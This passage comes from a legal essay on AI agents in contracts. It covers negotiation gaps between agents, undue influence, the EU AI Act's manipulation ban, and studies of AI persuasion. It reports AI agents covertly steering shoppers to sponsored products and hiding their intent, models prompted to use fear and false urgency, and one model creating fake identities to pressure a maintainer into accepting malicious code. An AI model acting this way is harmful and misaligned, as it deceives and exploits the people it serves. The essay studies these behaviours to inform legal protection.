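Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus scored 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets before learning which market was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

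With only 28 people, this split is consistent with anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent of people preferring Opus. Some may also have preferred their Haiku results because they liked the items, whatever the prices. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people did not notice their disadvantage. But nobody had told them to look for a disadvantage, so the ratings don't show that they could not have noticed it.

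The participants were volunteers from the company that made both models, and they were trading cheap goods with colleagues. Of the 69 participants, 17 did not finish the survey. The price differences may also be somewhat overstated, because only items that sold had prices, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

In ordinary shopping, having a weak agent may hurt buyers less than sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Weaker buyer agents paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong one did when facing the same strong seller. Two percent of the price of a $35,800 car is about $700. Weaker seller agents earned an average of 9.5 percent less than a strong one did when facing a strong buyer. The buyers knew each product's retail price, which may have limited how much a strong seller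 could charge them.

Some buyers' agents also lost money through plain mistakes. When they had a budget above the retail price, several of the weaker ones revealed it, and the seller then raised its price to match. Even the better agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. Someone who gives her agent a generous limit, just to be safe, may pay more as a result.

### When ability is a poor guide

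Weak agents can also accept deals that are worse than no deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told the agents to reject any contract that would lose money. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The three weakest models still agreed 19.2 percent of the time to contracts that would lose money for one side. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle three and zero for the strongest three.

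Almost all of these contracts came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36.2 percent of its negotiations. Usually the buyer had overestimated how much it would earn by reselling the goods. Newer models probably make this mistake much less often, but it could still affect someone whose cheap personal agent runs on an old model.

Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Across companies, however, ability did not reliably predict how well a model did. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from the other two companies, although it was about as good as they were at finding contracts with a large surplus.

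The agents' instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with every round of bargaining. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, buyers got about 67 percent of the surplus if the seller's gains shrank faster, and about 26 percent if the buyer's did. A firm could exploit this by telling its agent that the firm is in no hurry, while a customer who needs a car by Monday cannot honestly do the same.

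These results count against any legal rule that depends only on which side is more capable. A firm using a modest model with well-chosen instructions could win most of its negotiations, even against customers with more capable personal agents.

### Whether a worse deal is a defect of consent

Suppose a buyer's weak agent pays $14.45 for a lamp that a stronger agent would have bought for $12. Nobody threatened her or the agent, so there was no duress. She paid about 20 percent more than she could have, but no more than she was willing to pay, so a court would be very unlikely to call the price unconscionable, even under the Canadian test. The students who sold property to GPT-5 would have no better case, because they knew the price and their own limit and could have refused.

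The law seems right about this. To consent is to agree to the terms, and someone can agree to a price that isn't the best she could have got. If a contract were voidable whenever one party did worse than an excellent negotiator would have, almost every contract would be voidable.

She may have agreed only because she wrongly believed the price was about as good as she could get, but people who haggle badly with other people make the same mistake, and the law leaves them to bear the cost. The case against her consent is much stronger if the other side caused her mistake, for example by lying about a rival buyer, but then the lie is what undermines her consent.

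A better complaint might concern her choice of agent. The employees in Project Deal agreed to have Claude bargain for them, but they never approved the individual prices and did not know that some of them had a weaker model. Secrecy was reasonable in an experiment with small stakes, but a company that sold a personal agent while hiding that it regularly lost to shops' agents would be withholding something most buyers would want to know. Her claim would then be against that company, and the shop could keep its money. A later section covers what the providers of personal agents owe their users.

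Contracts that lose the user money are a harder case, because she has told her agent to refuse them. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions might release her from such a contract, especially if the other side's agent was capable enough to notice that her agent had miscalculated.

### Losses too small to notice

Suppose a household makes 500 purchases a year through a personal agent, averaging $40 each. If the shops' agents negotiate better and the household pays 2 percent too much, it loses 80 cents per purchase, or $400 a year. No single purchase would be worth a complaint, let alone a lawsuit, and none would come close to meeting the tests for duress or unconscionability. Ten million such households would lose $4 billion a year. Zhu, Sun and colleagues expect such losses to become significant if consumers rely on small models running on their own devices while large merchants use powerful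 ones.

Such losses add up only if the same people are repeatedly on the weaker side. When neighbours trade second-hand goods, someone might have the better agent one day and the worse one the next, so much of the loss would cancel out. But shops can spread the cost of a very good agent over thousands of sales, so their customers could regularly be on the weaker side. Competition might force shops to return some of the extra profit through lower prices, but customers with good agents would get those lower prices too and still pay less than everyone else.

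The household may also be better off overall. The $400 is its loss compared with a household whose agent is as good as the shops'. Its agent might save it more than that by finding cheaper shops, and would save it time. Nearly half of the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

Even so, the household has agreed to 500 prices without agreeing to lose $400 a year. It might well have refused to pay a shop the same amount as an annual fee. Someone who buys coffee every day may also be surprised by the yearly total, but she knows the price of each cup and can add it up whenever she likes. The household can't work out its loss, because it doesn't know how much of each price is overpayment.

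The household would also struggle to find out that it was overpaying by 2 percent. If the prices it pays normally vary by about 15 percent around the fair price, because of sales, delivery costs and so on, the average over *n* purchases has a standard error of 15/√*n* percent. The household would need 225 purchases for the overpayment to equal two standard errors, and it would have to know the fair price of every one. A regulator with records of 10,000 similar sales could easily detect the same overpayment, because the standard error would be only 0.15 percent.

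Anthropic could measure the gap in Project Deal because it ran the same market four times and could compare 782 sales. In ordinary commerce, a customer has only her own receipts, while the shops and the companies that run the agents hold the records that could show she overpaid.

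## Persuasion: undue influence and manipulation in law

A household that overpays by 2 percent still buys things it wants at prices it is willing to pay. A persuasive AI agent could change what the household wants, or how much it is willing to pay. Most persuasion is lawful. The American treatise writer Samuel Williston, in *Neither Persuasion Nor Pressure Of Circumstances Is Duress*, explains that argument, advice and even entreaty make a contract voidable only if a special relation gives one party ascendancy over the other, or if the persuasion goes so far that it coerces the will. The doctrine of undue influence covers both cases and requires neither a threat nor a lie.

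Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare. According to the textbook chapter RVCC's *Real Assent*, courts judge whether persuasion was unfair by considering how unfair the bargain was, whether she could get independent advice and how susceptible she was.

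### Pressure without threats or lies

The best-known American case on high-pressure persuasion is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him, but that there was no time to consult a lawyer and the district would dismiss him and publicise his arrest unless he resigned at once. They also told him that resigning would keep the incident quiet and allow him to find a teaching job elsewhere. He signed a resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, but the district refused to take him back.

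The court found no duress in these allegations, because the district had a legal duty to begin dismissal proceedings. It also found no relationship of trust, because an employer and employee who are negotiating the end of a job each look after their own interests. But it held that Odorizzi's account, if true, could amount to undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It let his case go ahead without deciding whether he was right, and listed seven common signs of excessive persuasion:

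- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting that the person finish at once
- putting extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of outside advisers for that person
- saying that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

Persuasion may be excessive when several of these signs occur together. The court described a Michigan case in which a broker and four other people woke a landowner at 1 a.m. and told her that an airport deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. By contrast, a shopper cannot return a dress just because the saleswoman used "all her wiles", and a buyer of desert land must keep it even if the seller persuaded him to expect another Palm Springs.

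The court also reasoned that undue influence can come from the victim's weakness or the persuader's strength, so a normal person facing extraordinary force is as badly mismatched as a weak person facing ordinary force. This is among the closest things contract law has to a rule about capability gaps. But the court admitted that judges had rarely set aside an agreement when the persuader hadn't misrepresented anything.

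The seven signs also fit AI agents poorly. No time or place is unusual for talking to an agent on a phone, and a customer may start the conversation herself at 2 a.m. A very persuasive agent would not need to hurry her. It could suggest that she sleep on it and still persuade her within a month. The signs would therefore expose a clumsy agent more easily than a skilled one.

### Whether a user can trust an AI assistant in the legal sense

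If an agent says it is working for the dealer, a buyer has no reason to assume that it will protect her. But Meta promotes its personal agent, Muse, as a helper. If Muse talked her into buying a Meta device, she could plausibly argue that their relationship justified her in assuming that it would not act against her welfare.

Meta could reply that everyone knows it sells things. The reasoning in *Odorizzi* supports this reply, at least where the assistant says clearly that it is now selling. But a warning may not end a user's trust. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if a person had meant it, even when people know that no one did. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen users' trust in it. Someone who keeps trusting an assistant after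 a clear warning might have no claim under section 177, because her trust would no longer be justified, even though she would be just as easy to exploit.

Her case is stronger if the assistant was secretly acting for the shop. In LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller*, a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold her property for far too little, without independent legal advice. The people who persuaded her were secretly acting for the buyers, and the court held that the contract was voidable. Such an assistant would be in a similar position to those people. If the assistant was not acting for the shop, section 177 would protect the sale, provided the shop supplied the goods in good faith and had no reason to know of the unfair persuasion.

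### The presumption of undue influence

Private persuasion is hard to prove, so English courts sometimes presume it. Allen (2022) recounts the leading case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). In 1868 a vicar introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined, accepted its rules of poverty and obedience, and gave its mother superior large sums of money and railway stock from her inheritance. She left in 1879 and sued for the gifts in 1885. At the time, The Spectator reported evidence that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The trial judge ruled against her, stressing that she had known the rules from the start and that her brother, a barrister, had advised her.

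The Court of Appeal looked instead at her situation when she made the gifts. By then she could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. The judges found that nobody had pressured her and that the superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. They still presumed undue influence, and the superior could not disprove it. Miss Allcard lost anyway, because she had waited six years after leaving to ask for her property back.

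Under the modern English rule, a claimant must first show a relationship of influence. Courts assume one between doctors and patients, solicitors and clients, and religious advisers and their followers. Anyone else has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party. In every case, the claimant must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation, for example because a gift is too large to be an ordinary act of friendship or charity. The other party then has to prove that she decided freely, usually by showing that she had independent advice.

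The claimant doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. Estates Gazette's report of *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a later English case, notes that a court can cancel a transaction even if nobody could criticise the person who benefited. In an Australian case that Allen describes, the court found undue influence when a woman gave her $87,000 family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community, even though they had told her that the gift was too large.

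This makes the presumption of undue influence unusually promising against AI agents. After *Quoine v B2C2*, a customer may be unable to show that anyone at a firm knew what its agent was doing. She would not need to show this if courts recognised a relationship of trust between users and their AI assistants. A user who signed her savings over to her assistant's maker could then require the company to prove that she had decided freely.

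But she could not use the presumption against a series of $40 purchases, because none of them calls for an explanation. The requirement can also work against unconventional people. Spivack (2010) argues that the doctrine of undue influence in American wills law mostly keeps inheritances within families or other relationships that fit social norms, and fails to protect elderly people from exploitation. Courts could make the same mistake if they were suspicious of any odd decision someone made after talking to an AI.

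### A mother's influence on a patient

Medical law also covers influence from people outside the transaction. In *Re T* (1992), a Court of Appeal case, a young woman called Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant and had severe pneumonia after a car accident. Her mother was a committed Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After spending time alone with her mother, she told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a blood transfusion. She refused again after travelling alone with her mother in an ambulance, and signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Staff had told her that she was unlikely to need blood. Her condition then worsened, doctors had to sedate her and put her on a ventilator, and her father and boyfriend went to court.

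The trial judge found that Miss T had decided voluntarily, despite her mother's influence. But he held that her refusal did not extend to a life-threatening emergency, partly because a doctor had wrongly reassured her that there were alternatives to blood. He therefore declared a transfusion lawful, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have supported a stronger ruling, that Miss T had been in no condition to decide and that, even if she had been, her mother's influence would have invalidated the refusal.

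On his account, persuasion can be as strong as the persuader likes, provided that the decision remains the patient's own. It is not her own if she states it only "for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think and decide for herself. Doctors should consider how tired, ill or depressed she is, and how close she is to the persuader. An AI companion that talks to a frightened patient all night could raise both concerns, because she may be tired and may feel close to it.

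Two features of the case would often be missing when an AI agent persuades a customer. A nurse was present and thought the sudden refusal strange, but ordinary purchases have no such bystander. Lord Donaldson also told doctors to go to court at once if they have real doubts about a refusal that could lead to a patient's death, whereas courts usually become involved in a purchase only afterwards.

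### What makes influence manipulative

Undue influence concerns whether a decision was really the person's own, while manipulation is a way of trying to influence her by evading or exploiting her judgement instead of giving her reasons. The car buyer from earlier sections can illustrate how manipulation differs from other kinds of influence.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the dealer's agent might do |
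|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives her relevant reasons | Show her that the other car needs new brakes |
| Deception | Gives her a false belief | Say that the other dealer has closed |
| Coercion | Threatens her so that refusing is unacceptable | Threaten to keep her old car unless she signs |
| Manipulation | Gets her to judge badly | Make her far more afraid of breakdowns than the risk warrants |

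Deception can also be a method of manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, for example, and fear should be proportionate to the danger. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from these settings. The relevant ideals are those the influencer accepts for that person, so someone who sincerely tries to share a fear she thinks justified is not manipulating anyone. Miss T's mother may have been sincere in this sense, yet Lord Donaldson thought her influence could invalidate her daughter's refusal.

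*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, whereas victims of coercion usually know what is happening to them. This definition fits online targeting well but guilt trips badly. A man who tells his sister that she will break their mother's heart may be manipulating her even if she sees exactly what he is doing. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if he is trying to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should.

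Both definitions assume that someone intends to influence the victim, so they fit poorly when an agent has learned a tactic from sales data. Klenk asks how we should judge influence that misleads people without any identifiable human intention behind it. He had earlier proposed that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the person. An agent trained only to increase sales could easily meet this description.

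### Saying only true things

Suppose the insurance customer with old pipes is choosing between the £40 policy and one for £65 that covers gradual leaks. The insurer's agent could mention 20 true and relevant facts. If it picks five and puts them in order, it has 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible messages. It has learned that she worries most late in the evening and that stories move her more than figures. At 11 p.m. it tells her about a family whose ceiling collapsed, then gives the cost of the repair and the price of the policy, but leaves out that such leaks are rare.

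If she ends up believing that collapses are common, the message may be a misleading half-truth. But if she already knows that they are rare, and the story only makes the danger feel closer, the agent has not deceived her. Under Noggle's definition, it has still manipulated her if it was trying to make her more afraid than the risk warrants. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, it has manipulated her if it exploited her anxiety in a way she could not see.

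Choosing and ordering facts to suit one listener isn't manipulative by itself, since good doctors and teachers do it all the time. A doctor may give a nervous patient the survival rate before the list of complications so that the patient can take in both. The doctor is guided by the patient's understanding, and would change the order if another worked better. An agent trained only on sales would switch to whatever sold more, even to a customer with new pipes who had no use for the cover. This is a good reason to call its method manipulative even when every sentence is true.

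Contract law would probably still enforce the policy. The agent belongs to the insurer, so the customer has no clear relationship of trust with it, and few of the seven signs are present.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
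- The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

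The EU AI Act's ban covers manipulative techniques that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so it can apply even where nobody at a firm planned the manipulation. The Act's preamble says that the provider need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it. The guidelines also say that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban and that financial harm can be significant.

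The insurer's agent may well satisfy every condition except the last, significant harm. The more expensive policy costs the customer an extra £300 a year, and she gets some cover for it. A regulator could argue that the harm is significant when the agent does the same to a million people, since the guidelines count scale as a factor, but the harm is less certain to qualify than if one person lost her life savings. Krook raises a related problem with therapy chatbots. The Act covers harms that build up over time, but he thinks it is unlikely to prevent those that come from months of seemingly insignificant conversations.

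The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025. A fine would not release the customer from her policy, because the Act leaves the validity of contracts to national law.

### Influence that nobody notices

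Odorizzi knew that two officials had pressed him to resign. A person who doesn't notice an agent's influence will usually think the decision was her own, so she has no reason to complain. If asked in court, she may honestly give testimony that hurts her own case. The standard for direct proof can be high. In disputes over wills, the Supreme Court of California has required evidence of pressure on the making of the will itself, not just of strong general influence or an opportunity to use it.

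An AI agent leaves a transcript, whereas only Miss T and her mother knew what the mother had said. But a transcript of the insurance conversation would contain only true, polite sentences, and it would not show what the customer would have done if the agent had chosen different sentences.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 customers would buy the £65 policy after a neutral explanation, and that tailored messages raise this to 300 without putting anyone off. Tailoring has then caused 100 sales, but the chance that any one of the 300 buyers is among them is one in three, and civil courts normally require a probability above one half. On these figures alone, all 300 would lose. More generally, if tailoring raises the chance of a sale from *p* to *q*, the share of buyers who bought because of it is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. This exceeds one half only if *q* is more than twice *p*, so an agent could increase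 sales by 90 percent without giving any buyer a winning case.

The insurer can measure the effect by sending neutral messages to some customers and tailored ones to others, and many firms already run such tests. A regulator with the results could prove that tailoring had changed what customers did as a group, but would still have to prove that the agent had impaired their judgement, because a clearer explanation can also increase sales. Records of how the firm trained the agent, and of what customers understood when they bought, would help to show whether the agent had impaired their judgement or explained the product more clearly.

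## How strongly AI agents persuade, and whether people notice

Researchers have tested how persuasive AI models are on thousands of volunteers, and some also checked whether people noticed they were being persuaded. An insurer could test its agent on customers in a similar way.

### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a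 non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in views, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The AI models beat the 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters lost even though they chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points when both took part in the same experiment.

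In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Because only £1 was at stake, the result may not carry over to much larger decisions, such as taking out a mortgage.

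These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on a new donation had also disappeared after about four and a half months. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

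The fading of persuasive effects matters less for contracts than for elections, because a customer who signs while persuaded ordinarily stays bound after the effect wears off, whereas a voter whose opinion drifts back can vote accordingly.

### More claims, accurate or not

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker than the unrestricted AI's and felt they had learned less from it.

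The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much each group persuaded, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. If people had given weight only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

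Thirteen groups are not many, but the participants' own ratings support the same conclusion. Their ratings of whether a partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Persuasive models may make many false claims. The 2025 study found that the chatbots' arguments tended to become less accurate as they included more information, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

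The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 54 percent, which works out to between four and five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but did no better.

It is also unclear how tight a limit has to be. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Instructing it to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from about 26 to 18, but did not detectably weaken the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cut their AI's replies much more and also slowed it down. They suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections.

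People may also object less because they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its position was fixed. People in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues offered less to players labelled as AI, so a customer might haggle harder with an AI agent than with a salesperson but question its claims less.

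### Steering people towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested persuasion in a shopping task. Its 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Of the books it showed them, the software randomly marked one in five as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

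| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

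To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's accuracy score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 percent of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded without a label, and 14.6 percent when it hid its intent. The labelled group's low score is odd, since the labels were on the screen. Some of these participants may have thought the question was about the chatbot's advice rather than the labels.

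The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised sponsored books warmly and explained why each would suit the reader. They gave the other books caveats or brief, flat descriptions, and these two tactics were the ones most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. An insurer's agent could do the same by describing its £65 policy in three lively paragraphs and its £40 policy in one dull sentence.

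These results affect whether an individual buyer could prove that persuasion caused her choice. By the calculation in the previous section, if the chatbot's arguments drove nobody away from sponsored books, the chance that they caused a particular sponsored choice is (61.2 − 26.8)/61.2, or about 56 percent, which is just enough for a civil court. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the chance is only about 34 percent. A firm that conceals its persuasion loses some sales, but its customers are less likely to notice the persuasion and would find it harder to prove their case.

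After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each of the five groups, between 30 and 39 percent kept it, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone about the sponsorship and let them decide again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction".

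This evidence of conviction is weak. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, so most of them cannot have cared much about their choice. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot did no more than show sponsored books first, so much of the five-point fall may have been a reaction to the sponsorship itself. Because the software chose sponsored books at random, they were on average no worse than the others. A real shop might promote whatever earned it most, so its customers could have more to regret.

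### Manipulative tactics in politics, finance and health

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments on whether an AI persuades better when told to use manipulative tactics. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. A third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear, social pressure and false urgency, and gave another version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

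Compared with the cards, the AI changed beliefs and behaviour most in finance, less in politics and least in health. The finance result is the most relevant to contracts. Participants who talked with the AI moved imaginary money and were also more likely to stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. This may be partly because the cards, which presented reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health.

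Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the political conversations, where they found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 percent from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally successful in politics. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures but not on most. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may have used fear when a conversation was already going badly.

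A regulator who looked only for manipulative phrases could therefore miss effective persuasion and penalise clumsy attempts that persuaded nobody. Such attempts may still wrong the customer, since an agent that tries to frighten her into a purchase treats her badly even if it fails.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that campaigned for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label added little information, because at least 98 percent of participants in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI.

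A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Since they saw all this information together, the experiment cannot show which part mattered.

A more general warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political views by 48 percent. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

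Salvi and colleagues' warning and labels did much less. They lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with a margin of error from an increase of about one point to a reduction of about 12. Even a 12-point reduction would remove only about a third of what persuasion had added over the neutral chatbot. The researchers also tested the labelled version in a separate experiment, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

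The topic may explain part of the difference. Someone with a political opinion has a position to defend, while someone looking for a novel may welcome a suggestion even from a biased source. A "Sponsored" label also doesn't reveal that the chatbot is underselling the other books, the tactic that seemed to matter most. None of these experiments tested whether shoppers would resist better if they saw the chatbot's instructions.

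### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, participants agreed to discuss a set topic and then spent several minutes talking with a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

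Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should see the results outside the laboratory. He finds no evidence of them.

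This is a strong reason not to predict elections from short experiments, but it is less reassuring about sales. People may seldom discuss a given economic policy with a chatbot, but a customer who asks an agent which insurance to buy has started the relevant conversation herself. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, participants chose sponsored books about 14 points more often after a single session with the chatbot that hid its intent than with the neutral one. However, they had no particular book in mind that the chatbot had to talk them out of, so covert persuasion might work much less well on a customer who already knows which policy she wants.

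### Looking for the signs of undue influence

In *Odorizzi*, the California court listed seven signs of excessive persuasion. Few of them appear in these experiments.

| Sign | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Unusual time | No. Participants chose to take part during announced hours or when a study was open. |
| Unusual place | No. They took part online, where such conversations normally happen. |
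| Insistence on finishing at once | Not reported. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could leave after two exchanges. |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Partly. False urgency was among the tactics that Akbulut and colleagues asked for, but it was not among the most common. |
| Several persuaders against one person | No. Each participant faced one persuader. |
| No outside advisers | Yes, but because of the researchers' rules. |
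| A statement that there is no time for advice | Not reported. |

Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window. Real customers could open another tab or ask a friend, so these experiments may overstate how well an agent could persuade customers who do so. But customers have to think of checking, and most of the book buyers noticed nothing that would have prompted them to.

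The concern behind the court's sign about several persuaders applies to AI agents better than its literal wording does. The court was worried about one tired man facing two officials. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation makes about as many as eight coached debaters would, but it appears to be one polite correspondent. An agent can also pose as several people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but he refused.

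The court's signs of undue influence describe pressure, but Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people mostly with information, and the manipulative version of Gemini was no more effective in politics than the other version. If an agent convinced a customer this way, she would struggle to show undue influence, because it would not have worn her down. The law might reasonably let her choice stand, but only if the agent convinced her in an acceptable way.

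### Informed and content, or misled

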